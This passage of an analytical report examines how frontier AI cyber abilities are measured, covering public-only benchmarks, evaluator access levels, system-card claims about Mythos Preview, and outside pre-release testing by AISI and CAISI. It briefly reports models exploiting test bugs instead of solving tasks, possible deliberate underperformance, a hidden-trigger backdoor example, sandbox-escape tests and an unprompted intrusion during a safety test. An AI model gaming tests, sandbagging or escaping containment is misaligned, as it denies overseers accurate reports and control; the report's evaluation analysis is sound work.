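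Even so, it reports that the best scores on Cybench rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. On Irregular's hardest private tasks, which require a model to combine several flaws or work out an undocumented protocol, success rates stayed near zero until mid-2025 and reached about 60% by late autumn.

Irregular does not explain why it left out unreleased models, but confidentiality is a more likely reason than reproducibility. Under terms like those OpenAI has published, Irregular would have needed permission to publish scores from an unreleased checkpoint. Others couldn't reproduce the results even for public models, because Irregular keeps its tasks private to stop models from learning them in training.

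The restriction to public models matters most for Irregular's conclusions about what models could not do. Irregular found that the models on sale in late 2025 struggled in open-ended environments and could not carry out a fully autonomous intrusion. By late February 2026, Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos Preview, which later finished AISI's range. Irregular may well have been right about public models, but a company that took its report as a description of all existing models could have put off preparations it needed to make.

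### What each level of access lets an evaluator conclude

Charnock and colleagues separate three aspects of an evaluator's access. One of these, *model access*, is what the evaluator can do with the model. With black-box access, evaluators can send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and lets evaluators fine-tune the model on their own data. White-box access gives evaluators full access to the model's internal calculations.

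*Model information* covers the training data, the set-up of the finished product, the developer's own test results and the safeguards. The *evaluation time frame* ranges from no time before release to more than 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues combine the three aspects into access levels, AL1 to AL3:

| Level | Model access | Information and time | What an evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
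| AL1 | Black-box, including checkpoints, versions that do not refuse, the model's written reasoning and the option to turn classifiers off | Minimal information; at least 20 business days | Basic assurance, probably finding only obvious vulnerabilities |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, word probabilities and the classifiers' responses | More detail on the set-up and the developer's test methods; at least 20 business days | A more reliable estimate of ability, and targeted tests of the safeguards |
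| AL3 | Adds the model's internal calculations and full access to the classifiers | Full internal reports and details of training data; more than 20 business days | Probably the most accurate estimate of maximum ability, and a check on the developer's reported results |

More access of one kind does not always make up for a lack of another kind. For instance, if a model has learned from its training data to misbehave when a prompt contains a secret phrase, an evaluator who can only send prompts may never find the phrase, even with a full description of the data.

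Someone who tests only public models does not even reach AL1. Charnock and colleagues think such a tester cannot reliably evaluate a model, because safeguards may hide its real ability and usage limits may leave too few results for sound statistics. This is mainly a problem when a model fails a task, since it may have refused or had too few attempts rather than lacked the ability. For Sol, METR had the final version, a version without guardrails and the model's raw reasoning, so it could tell these causes apart much better than an ordinary customer.

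The levels are rough categories that Charnock and colleagues drew from the literature, expert discussions and their reading of the EU's code of practice for AI developers. They describe AL1 evaluators as having too little time to design their own tests, although AL1 and AL2 allow the same minimum of 20 days. The case for AL3 also comes from research on open models, since no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed one. Evaluators often get much less time than any level provides. Those who tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release had about a week.

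### The argument that only public models matter

Some researchers might leave out unreleased models even if they could get them. Their argument would run roughly as follows:

1. A model can help an attacker only if the attacker can use it.
2. Most attackers can use only public models.
3. Tests of public models, as sold, show what attackers can get from them.
4. The results stay accurate long enough for defenders to act on them.

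If all of this is true, tests of public models measure the risk that matters.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, provide some support for testing only public models, although they do not argue for it. They stress that even a capable model does little harm if attackers do not adopt it. For example, language models write convincing phishing emails, but the FBI recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. Lukošiūtė and Swanda suggest that scammers were probably not limited by their ability to write the emails. If attackers don't always adopt tools that anyone can use, a model they cannot access seems even less relevant. But the same evidence shows that scores for public models are also a poor measure of risk.

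A model can now be dangerous even when no attacker is using it. In July 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test without any attacker directing them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, responded that public release was "no longer the important barrier for harm". The risk of this kind of accident depends on the models a developer runs internally.

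Most attackers probably have only public models, but a government agency that stole the weights of an unreleased model could do more damage than thousands of criminals with public ones. Restricted release also gives more people access to unreleased models. Glasswing began with twelve launch partners and more than 40 other organisations, and in June Anthropic added roughly 150 more. These organisations use the model for defence, but a dishonest employee or a stolen password at any of them could give an attacker access to it.

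Safeguards make it doubtful that tests of public models show what attackers can get from them. An evaluator who follows the rules stops when the model refuses, but an attacker may keep rewriting the request or opening new accounts until something works. OpenAI's internal test of GPT-5.6 Sol showed that a test of a public model can measure mostly its refusals, which protect defenders only until attackers get past the safeguards.

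The results also go out of date quickly. If a team spends three months testing and another two on writing and review, open-weight models may, by AISI's estimate, have caught up with the tested models by the time the team publishes. Defenders planning for the next year therefore need to know what unreleased models can do now to forecast what public models will soon do. Lee and Brumley included Mythos Preview to show where public models were heading.

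The argument does justify using public-only tests for the narrower purpose of finding out what an ordinary customer can do with today's models. That information helps a company decide which of its systems to repair this month. But the tests are a poor basis for claims about the most capable models in existence, or about how much time defenders have.

### Why public results are a lower bound

Write *P*(*t*) for the true ability, on some test, of the best model that is public in month *t*, and *F*(*t*) for that of the best model in existence, released or not. Every public model is also an existing model, so

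*F*(*t*) ≥ *P*(*t*).

The dates used in a chart widen the difference. Researchers usually plot a model at its release date, although the developer had it earlier. If developers finish each model *L* months before release, the best public model of month *t* + *L* already exists in month *t*. If public scores also rise by *b* points a month, then

*F*(*t*) − *P*(*t*) ≥ *b* × *L*.

For instance, if public scores rise by four points a month and developers hold each model for two months before releasing it, the best existing model is at least eight points ahead of the best public one. The gap is larger if a developer has an even better model it does not plan to release.

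The inequality applies to true ability, and a measured score can be too high if the model saw the answers in training or cheated. A fitted trend line is a less reliable bound than the best public score, because it can pass above some of the models it describes. If progress slows, extending the line into the future can overestimate every model. Irregular's charts, by contrast, usually understate the best public model because they average the success rates of the strongest public models at each date.

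The gap between this lower bound and the true figure depends on the test. In Lee and Brumley's main experiment, none of the eight public models ran code of its own choosing through any of the 41 browser flaws. GPT-5.5 came closest. It took control of the program's execution on one flaw, but ran its own code there only when the researchers used OpenAI's command-line tool instead of their standard set-up. Mythos Preview succeeded on 18 of the 41 under the standard set-up, with the same limit of 300 turns. A study of only public models would have reported zero successes, and readers might have concluded that AI could not yet do the task.

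The public score was a much closer bound on ExploitGym. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) lists 157 successes out of 898 for Mythos Preview and 120 for GPT-5.5, or about 17% against 13%. GPT-5.5 has scored higher on ExploitGym elsewhere, so these figures probably apply only to one set of test conditions. In these results, the public score alone would have understated Mythos Preview's by about four percentage points, compared with 44 points for full code execution on ExploitBench.

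### CryptanalysisBench and the missing models

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran et al., 2026) tests whether models can break cryptographic schemes, the methods computers use to encrypt, sign and check data. Most of the schemes were losing entries in competitions held by NIST, the US standards body. The model reads a scheme's code and writes an attack program, which the benchmark tests against fresh secret keys. In the main tests, each model got two attempts of two hours per scheme and needed to succeed only once.

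The easier part of the benchmark has 49 schemes with known practical attacks. The Claude models broke the following numbers of them:

| Model | Schemes broken, out of 49 |
|---|---:|
| Haiku 4.5 | 0 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 9 |
| Opus 4.6 | 30 |
| Opus 4.7 | 34 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 34 |
| Opus 4.8 | 36 |
| Sonnet 5 | 37 |
| Mythos 5 | 42 |

Without Mythos 5, the table shows a jump after Sonnet 4.5 and then little change, with the last four public models within three schemes of one another. A reader could easily think progress had nearly stopped. With Mythos 5 included, it looks as if there was still room to improve.

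Five extra schemes out of 49 is a small lead. The evidence is stronger on the harder part of the benchmark, which has 142 schemes, nearly all without a published practical attack. Fluri and colleagues tested these at full strength and in weakened versions. Mythos 5 broke at least one version of 61 schemes, compared with 37 for Opus 4.8 and between 24 and 31 for the other three models. Some of these successes relied on programming errors or mistakes made in weakening the scheme. But when Fluri and colleagues counted only genuine attacks on the hardest weakened versions, Mythos 5 broke about eight schemes and the other models about one each.

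Mythos 5's lead might shrink if the public models had more time. With sixteen hours per scheme instead of two, Mythos 5 broke 47 of the 49 easier schemes, a gain equal to its lead over Sonnet 5 at two hours. Across the whole benchmark, in most cases where Mythos 5 succeeded only with the extra time, it had already found the weakness within two hours and needed longer only to finish the attack. The public models often failed at the same stage, but Fluri and colleagues gave only Mythos 5 the longer limit, so nobody knows how far the others would have caught up.

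Fluri and colleagues had unusual access to Mythos 5. Three of the eight authors work at Anthropic, and the team could test the model only through them. They also tried to test GPT-5.6 and Fable 5, but the models' safeguards blocked the tests. Results from public models alone would have looked nearly flat, even though Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5 and is equally capable, was already on sale.

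Testing only public models can bias a series of studies. Developers put their strictest cyber safeguards on their most capable models, so those models are the most likely to be missing from a public-only sample. Progress seems to slow if researchers leave them out, and ability may even seem to fall if refusals are counted as failures.

### What a public-only study should state

A study that covers only public models should give the date of each test and the release date of each model, so readers can tell how old the results are. It should name the exact versions, because developers sometimes update a model without changing its name. It should also describe which safeguards were on and count refusals separately from failed attempts. If a model's safeguards made testing impossible, the study should name the model it left out, as Fluri and colleagues did in a footnote.

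A study should also report how much effort went into its tests, including the number of attempts, the tools, and the limits on time or turns. It should also include how cheating was scored, because this can change the result greatly. When METR tested Sol, the model often exploited bugs in the test instead of solving the task. METR estimated that Sol had a 50% chance of completing tasks about 11 hours long if cheating counted as failure, and tasks more than 270 hours long if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement.

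Above all, the study should state clearly that it does not measure the best models in existence. Irregular's note states that all the data come from public models but does not explain what that means for the conclusions. If CryptanalysisBench had covered only public models, it could have reported that the best public Claude model it could test broke 37 of 49 schemes in two attempts of two hours each. It could also have stated that safeguards prevented tests of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and that unreleased models might do better.

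## What a system card can show about an unreleased model

People who cannot test an unreleased model depend largely on what its developer publishes. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic published a system card and a technical post on the same day. The post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), described how Anthropic's own team had tested the model.

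A system card is an interested party's account of its own model. Anthropic built the model, chose the tests, ran most of them and decided which results to publish, and its business benefits if readers are impressed. The card is still worth taking seriously, because nobody knows the model better than the company that built it, but some kinds of claim in it deserve more weight than others.

### Five kinds of claim

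| Kind of claim | Example from the Mythos Preview card | What it supports | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 83% on CyberGym, with one attempt per task | The tested version does about this well on similar tasks in the same conditions | Answers in the training data, grading errors, or a much lower score when outsiders repeat the test |
| Demonstrated feat | Working exploits for Firefox's JavaScript engine | The model has done this at least once | An exploit that does not run, or human help that the developer left out |
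| Failure | No new way out of a well-configured sandbox | These testers, with their tools and budget, did not get the model to do it | A single success |
| Threshold judgement | The model does not cross the threshold for automating AI research | The developer weighed its evidence and came to this view | New evidence, or a good reason to weigh the old evidence differently |
| Quoted outside finding | First model to complete a private cyber range | A tester reported this about the version it had | The tester's own report, if it differs or adds important limits |

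Threshold judgements are the hardest for an outsider to check. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the ability to compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview falls short of it, but "with less confidence than for any prior model". It based this conclusion mainly on its staff's daily experience with the model. In a survey, staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, and Anthropic calculated that this would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of two. Someone who accepts the survey but not the calculation could reach a different conclusion. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic also attributed its recent gains to human research, but acknowledged that this was the evidence it could least support in public.

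A system card can misstate what outside testers found. One day after publishing the card, Anthropic corrected its account of Eleos AI Research's findings on the model's welfare because it did not match the latest version of Eleos's report. The card does not name the outside cyber testers, so readers cannot easily look up what those testers wrote.

### Why a success proves more than a failure

If a model writes a working exploit, that shows it can, even if it fails on later attempts. A failure may only mean that the testers' elicitation was poor, or that the model refused or deliberately did badly. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one.

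Their main example is CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write past the end of a block of memory. Researchers on Project Naptime then gave the same model a better scaffold, the software that supplies a model with tools and instructions. It exploited 71% of the flaws in one attempt and all of them when given several. The model had not changed, so treating the 5% as its limit would have badly underestimated it.

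A success proves ability only if the test worked and the model did not already know the answer. Carlini and colleagues noticed that Mythos Preview sometimes referred to published instructions when they asked it to exploit old Linux flaws. They preferred zero-days partly because a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody had found. Success on one task is also fairly weak evidence of ability on very different tasks.

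The card reports that an early snapshot failed to complete a cyber range that simulated industrial equipment and found no new exploits in a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. Anthropic calls the outside results a lower bound, but a few lines later it says the size of the improvement "is bounded by" the model's failure on the industrial range within the token limit. That failure limits only the ability that the testers showed, and the model may be capable of more. The range may have been AISI's Cooling Tower, which a later checkpoint completed.

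A model's failures in testing still have some use. Barnett and Thiergart point out that, for misuse, evaluators only need to be better than attackers at drawing out a model's abilities. If a skilled team with an unguarded model and a large budget cannot get it to escape a sandbox, an amateur with the public version probably can't either. This inference is weaker if attackers steal the weights or develop better scaffolds than the testers had.

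### Incentives to exaggerate and to understate

A company has reasons to exaggerate what its model can do, because claiming to have an extraordinarily capable model attracts customers and investors even before the model is on sale. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* accuses Anthropic of this in its title. But a company also has reasons to understate what its model can do. A model below a threshold needs fewer safeguards, can go on sale sooner, and alarms officials and the public less.

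One card can be subject to both incentives, so a determined sceptic could dismiss every high score as marketing and every low one as evasion. No result could then count as evidence, and knowing the incentives would not help a reader interpret the card.

A developer's incentives vary from claim to claim, and the reader can usually work out whether they favour exaggeration or understatement. No threshold in Anthropic's policy required it to withhold Mythos Preview because of its cyber skills, so an impressive cyber result brought attention without triggering new duties, and any error is more likely to be an exaggeration. Crossing the threshold for automated AI research would have had consequences, so understatement is the greater worry in that judgement. Some claims are subject to both pressures. For example, OpenAI's "Critical" rating of Astra drew attention to the model's skill but also obliged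 the company to strengthen its protections.

Admissions that make a product look worse deserve extra weight because the people making them gain little by it. For example, Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found many Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but could not exploit any of them remotely, even after several thousand scans.

The decision to withhold the model is limited evidence of what it can do. Giving up sales would suggest that Anthropic believes its own warnings, but Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reports that the company never formally planned a general release, according to Logan Graham, who leads its frontier red team. It is therefore hard to know how much in sales Anthropic gave up. Even if the company was sincere, it could have been mistaken about the model's abilities.

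### Which version the card describes

An accurate test result can still mislead if it comes from a different version of the model. OpenAI tested o1, a reasoning model it released in December 2024, for dangerous capabilities using a near-final checkpoint, and it considered the later changes too small to affect the results. Critics objected that modest changes late in training might be enough to take a model across a capability threshold, so a company using the same procedure could release such a model without realising it. Even for the checkpoint OpenAI tested, the low scores were only lower bounds on capability.

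Unless Anthropic states otherwise, every result in the Mythos Preview card comes from the final snapshot with its safeguards. The alignment chapter includes behaviour from earlier snapshots, and some of the tests for catastrophic risks used the helpful-only version. The card also gives the settings for Anthropic's own cyber tests, in which extended thinking was off but the model had a "think" tool that let it reason between steps.

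The rule is clearly better than guessing, but it doesn't settle which version outside testers used. Anthropic describes the version it gave outside cyber testers only as "an early snapshot", with no name or date. Readers cannot tell how much it differed from the final model or whether another group tested the same snapshot. The September cards do provide other useful information, including Anthropic's statement about shared weights and OpenAI's dated revisions. If developers gave each checkpoint a short name and printed it beside every result, including outsiders' results, readers could match results across reports.

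### How far a claim should move a reader

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine a developer's claim with other evidence. It works with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The numbers below are invented.

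Suppose a reader thinks there is a 25% chance that a new model can write exploits for a certain browser, which means odds of 1 to 3. The developer then claims that it can. The reader estimates a 60% chance that the developer would publish this claim if it were true and a 10% chance if it were false, because companies sometimes make mistakes or exaggerate. The developer is therefore six times as likely to publish the claim if it is true, so the odds become 2 to 1 and the probability rises to 67%. An outside tester with its own access to the model then confirms the claim. If that confirmation is eight times as likely when the claim is true, the odds become 16 to 1 and the probability rises to 94%.

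Now suppose the developer reports that the model could not escape a sandbox. The reader again starts with odds of 1 to 3, this time that the model lacks the ability. If it does lack the ability, it will certainly fail the test. If it has the ability, the testers may still miss it, with probability *m*, so the ratio is 1/*m*. If *m* is two thirds, the ratio is only 1.5. If an outside team also fails to get the model to escape, and would have missed a real ability half the time, that team's ratio is 2.

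| Evidence | The model has the ability | The model lacks the ability |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before any report | 25% | 25% |
| After the developer's report | 67% (ratio 6) | 33% (ratio 1.5) |
| After an outside test agrees | 94% (ratio 8) | 50% (ratio 2) |

A reader should be nearly convinced that the model has the ability after two reports of success, but should still give it an even chance after two reports of failure. For a report of failure to be as strong evidence as the developer's report of success, the testers would have to miss a real ability only one time in six. More time, better tools and a version of the model without refusals all reduce this miss rate, *m*, so a report of failure is weak evidence unless it describes these conditions.

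Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if the second estimates what the outside test adds once the reader knows the developer's claim. If the outsiders only checked the developer's transcripts, they might catch a grading error but miss that the developer had left out its worst runs. With a ratio of 2 for that kind of check, the probability in the positive case would be 80%, not 94%.

### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos Preview

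The 100% score on Cybench is accurate but has little value. It comes from ten attempts at each of 35 challenges, and Anthropic itself calls the benchmark "no longer sufficiently informative" about the best models. The company also notes that some scores differ from those it published earlier because it found that its grading had marked correct answers as wrong.

CyberGym still distinguished the models when the card came out, with scores of 83% for Mythos Preview and 67% for Opus 4.6. Axios describes the 83.1% as the share of cases in which the model reproduced a flaw and created a proof of concept "to exploit" it, but the test only requires the model to reproduce the flaw. A program can crash a browser without taking control of it, so the news report makes the result sound stronger than it was.

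In the most frequently quoted comparison, Mythos Preview developed working Firefox exploits 181 times, while Opus 4.6 did so twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini and colleagues, who report these counts, add that Mythos Preview achieved partial control another 29 times. *Firefox 147*, a transcription of the card's results, gives 72.4% for Mythos Preview and 0.8% for Opus 4.6 over 250 attempts, which matches those counts.

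Almost all of the 181 successful attempts used the same two bugs, which Mythos Preview kept choosing even when Anthropic told it to start from a different crash. It still outperformed the older models after Anthropic removed those two bugs. Overall, it used four distinct bugs to run its own code, while Opus 4.6 used one, unreliably. That is a substantial improvement, but much less striking than the figure of 181.

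The missing browser sandbox also matters here. Carlini and colleagues mention it in a footnote, but later in the post they write that all the exploits they discuss worked with every defence enabled. That can't include the Firefox test, so the later sentence is best read as covering only the exploits described around it.

The zero-days are the strongest evidence in the post. Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated container and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the files by how likely they were to contain bugs, and the researchers then ran many copies at once, each starting from a different file. Another copy checked whether each reported bug was real and important. Most of the reported flaws involve illegal uses of memory, which a standard tool can detect, so false alarms were easy to remove.

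Three of the flaws show how widely vulnerabilities can vary in seriousness. A 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD lets an attacker crash a machine remotely. A 16-year-old bug in the video software FFmpeg is probably hard to exploit, according to Carlini and colleagues. A 17-year-old bug in FreeBSD, another operating system, gives an attacker complete control of certain file servers. Mythos Preview found the FreeBSD bug and wrote the exploit without further human help. An outside company had shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same bug with human guidance, so this case is better evidence of greater autonomy than of an entirely new skill.

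Outsiders could not check most of the other claims in April, because maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws and publishing details of the rest would have helped attackers. Anthropic published cryptographic hashes instead. A hash is a short string calculated from a document. Nobody can feasibly recover the document from it or produce another document with the same hash. When Anthropic publishes a report, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company had that exact report in April. Until then, as Carlini and colleagues admit, the hash proves nothing about the contents of the document, which could even be empty. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* adds that the company never removes a hash from its public ledger, so it cannot drop a failed claim unnoticed.

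The claim of "thousands" of serious vulnerabilities was weaker at the time. It extrapolated from 198 reports that hired experts had reviewed. The experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. These figures measure agreement about severity in selected reports. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) objects that they don't show how often the model reported flaws in safe code.

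Later figures resolve much of this objection. On a dashboard dated 2 November, Anthropic (2026) lists 37,966 candidate findings. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2% of those reviewed. The other 31,590 may have a lower confirmation rate. Anthropic said in April that it sent the most severe bugs for review, so the reviewed findings are probably not a random sample. Maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 findings reported to them, about 12%. An unpatched finding might be wrong, or a small team of volunteers might not have got to it yet.

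Software makers are better placed than Anthropic to confirm these findings, since false reports waste their time. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits Mythos Preview and other AI models with helping to find an "unprecedented number" of hidden security bugs in Firefox. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* explains that the official advisory has only 41 entries because some combine several bugs.

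The developers of curl, however, found that only one of the five issues a Mythos scan had marked as confirmed was a real vulnerability. One of the other four was an ordinary bug rather than a false alarm, according to Fort in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*. One in five is far below 94%, but the results can be consistent, because false alarms will make up a larger share of even a careful tool's reports when few flaws remain.

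Outsiders partly confirmed Anthropic's exploit claims in May. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic ran its own models on ExploitBench and sent the transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified them. Across two versions of the test, Mythos Preview exploited 21 of the 41 flaws to run code of its own choosing. This is stronger evidence than a score that only Anthropic has seen, but weaker than a test that outsiders ran themselves.

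### Could other models have found the same bugs?

AISLE, which sells its own AI system for finding vulnerabilities, based its claim about small open models on a simple experiment. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort showed eight small or cheap models the vulnerable functions from the FreeBSD and OpenBSD code. Each model got one prompt and no tools. All eight found the FreeBSD flaw. One recovered the whole OpenBSD flaw, and another recovered part of it.

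The models had a lot of help. For FreeBSD, Fort told them that an important length value came from the incoming network packet, which an attacker can control. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out that the OpenBSD prompt told them to consider what happens when sequence numbers wrap around, which is central to the bug. Fort says his experiments did not show open models finding and exploiting the flaws on their own. He also asked the models how they would build an exploit but did not have them build one.

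After a reader pointed out a problem, Fort ran six of the models on both the vulnerable and the repaired FreeBSD function, three times each. The models reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the vulnerable code, but also in 12 of 18 runs on the repaired code. *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compares the task to "distinguishing a needle from a single straw", because the models were given the function to examine, whereas Mythos Preview had to search a larger body of code for the flaw.

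Suppose a program has 1,000 functions and one of them is vulnerable. A model that always recognises a real flaw, but also wrongly flags two thirds of safe functions, will raise about 667 alarms, only one of them correct. If a researcher shows it only the vulnerable function, it gets a perfect score. Its false alarm rate may well be lower on ordinary code than on repaired functions, which look very much like vulnerable ones, but even a rate of 5% would produce about 50 false alarms.

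*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, from May 2026, made the task harder than Fort's. Each model received the whole file that contained the flaw (two files for FreeBSD) and had to find the flaw. It could read and search the code but had no internet access, and the prompts left out the official descriptions of the bugs and their fixes. The six tasks included one each from OpenBSD, FreeBSD and Linux and three from FFmpeg. Three models attempted each task three times, for a total of 54 attempts. The researchers checked by hand whether each answer matched the flaw that the maintainers had fixed.

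GPT-5.5 succeeded in 5 of 18 attempts, finding the FreeBSD flaw in every attempt at it and one FFmpeg flaw twice. A Claude model succeeded once, on FreeBSD, and the open-weight Kimi K2 never did. The paper lists the Claude model as Opus 4.7, but the identifier it gives, claude-opus-4-20250514, seems to belong to Opus 4, from May 2025. Its score may therefore be weak evidence about the public Claude models of 2026.

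The models did not fail for lack of ideas. They submitted 53 candidate flaws between them, but usually settled on something in the file that looked plausible and missed the flaw that the maintainers had fixed. The security company Semgrep reportedly had a similar result with other models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The results for the two best-known bugs depend heavily on how much of the search someone else had already done:

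| What the model received | Tests | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vulnerable function, with hints | Fort, eight models | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 in full |
| The vulnerable file | Semgrep, several models | None | None |
| The vulnerable file or files | *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, three models | 4 of 9 attempts | 0 of 9 attempts |
| The whole project | Carlini and colleagues, Mythos Preview | Found | Found in a search of about 1,000 runs |

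The benchmark does not prove that Mythos Preview is better, because nobody ran Mythos Preview on it. With only three attempts, a model that has a 20% chance of finding a flaw on each attempt would miss it about half the time. Anthropic made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD for less than $20,000, while each GPT-5.5 attempt on the benchmark cost about $3.40. The paper concludes that the public evidence cannot yet separate the model's ability from the effort put into the search.

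AISLE argues that a good system around a cheap model can do the searching and checking. In a follow-up, *System Over Model*, AISLE says it scanned a whole codebase without telling the model where to look, and reports new FreeBSD bugs that maintainers confirmed. AISLE has a product to sell, so its claims deserve the same scrutiny as Anthropic's, but maintainers' confirmation is good evidence for either company's claims. AISLE has probably shown that finding simple flaws like the FreeBSD one does not require an unreleased model. Its case is much weaker for finding subtle flaws like the OpenBSD one and for writing exploits.

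### Citing a system card

Researchers and officials often have to use a card before better evidence exists. A few rules make mistakes less likely:

- **Say who ran the test.** "Anthropic reports" is accurate for the Firefox result, and "researchers found" is not. If outsiders only checked transcripts, say that too.
- **Identify the version.** Give the snapshot if the developer names it, the safeguards that were on, and the date of the card.
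- **Keep the denominator and the conditions.** A fair account of the Firefox result is that Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 of 250 attempts, mostly through the same two bugs, without the browser's sandbox. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which of the thousand runs that would be.
- **Never turn a failure into "cannot".** Write that the model did not succeed within a given budget, and state the budget.
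- **Count each piece of evidence once.** Ten news reports about one card are still one claim by one company. A software maker that fixes the reported bugs provides new evidence.
- **Ask for stronger evidence before removing a safeguard than before adding one.** A developer's own report of a dangerous success can be enough to justify faster patching or tighter access, because these steps are fairly cheap to reverse. A developer's report of failure should not be enough to justify a wider release, since the company can't recall what attackers have already learned or stolen.

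## How outsiders test models before release

The best check on a system card is a test by people who did not build the model. These outsiders can test it before release only if the developer gives them access, so the developer largely decides who tests it, which version they get and how long they have.

### The steps of a pre-release test

Outside testers first need an agreement with the developer, which is usually voluntary. In its first year, the UK's AISI focused on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones, but it needs developers' consent to get access to them. In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without letting AISI test it first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times. Similar US organisations did get access. This was reportedly the first time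 AISI had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model, and Anthropic had given no reason when the story appeared.

The agreement also covers money and publication. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free tokens.

The developer then supplies a checkpoint. The agreement determines whether evaluators can only send prompts or can also examine the model's internal calculations. For cyber tests, the developer usually reduces the safeguards. AISI can switch off the classifiers that block hacking requests, because developers treat it as a trusted tester.

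Next, the evaluators set up the tasks and run the model many times. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 exercise that compared an established cyber range with a new one. AISI tested seven models in 122 runs, including 43 with Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent, a model that uses tools to work through many steps by itself, ran in a virtual machine isolated from AISI's other systems. AISI gave the agents open internet access because a human attacker would have it.

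Evaluators report to the developer first. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it sent OpenAI an interim report on 1 August, and the model came out that month. OpenAI described the evaluation in its system card, and METR published its own account. Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR's account left out, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and the exact wording of a list of questions METR had asked OpenAI. He wrote that the omissions did not affect METR's conclusions.

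AISI also gives developers its findings so that they can strengthen their safeguards before a wider release. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* points out that AISI does not approve or ban models. The developer decides whether a worrying result delays a release.

### CAISI and the US voluntary tests

In the United States, the main government tester is CAISI, part of the Commerce Department. On 5 May 2026 the department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let CAISI test their models before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to do. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and developers supply versions with reduced safeguards, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, only some of which covered unreleased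 models.

Access did not guarantee thorough testing. In *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, Gold quotes a Georgetown University analyst who said that CAISI lacks the staff and computing power of the big technology companies. Cybersecurity Dive found it unclear which testing standards CAISI would use.

The government soon began to restrict public information about this work. By 11 May the Commerce Department had removed its web page about the new agreements (Reuters, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026). According to sources in a June Wall Street Journal article, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, White House officials had told CAISI to take the announcement down while they completed an executive order on AI.

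President Trump signed the order on 2 June. According to the same article, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, then told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put the order into effect. CAISI continued to evaluate models internally. The article relies on unnamed sources, but later reporting also found that publication had stopped. In July, AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI of the open-weight model Kimi K3, so the restriction was apparently not total.

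Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that by 4 August the White House had completed the testing framework the order required. The tests are meant to measure a model's offensive cyber skill before release, but companies can decline to take part. Outsiders still know few details. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in early November the administration refused to give key documents about the framework to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them. The two sides had reached an agreement over the lawsuit in September.

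The halt has continued since the work on the framework ended. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* found in November that the centre was still not publishing its research. The government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and it had no permanent leader. Two former officials told AP that the government had recently asked CAISSI staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to suit the industry, while others think closer ties to the president could bring it more influence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's.

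CAISSI may know more about the cyber gap than almost any other outside body, but other researchers cannot use its results to estimate the gap until it publishes them.

### Two pre-release results

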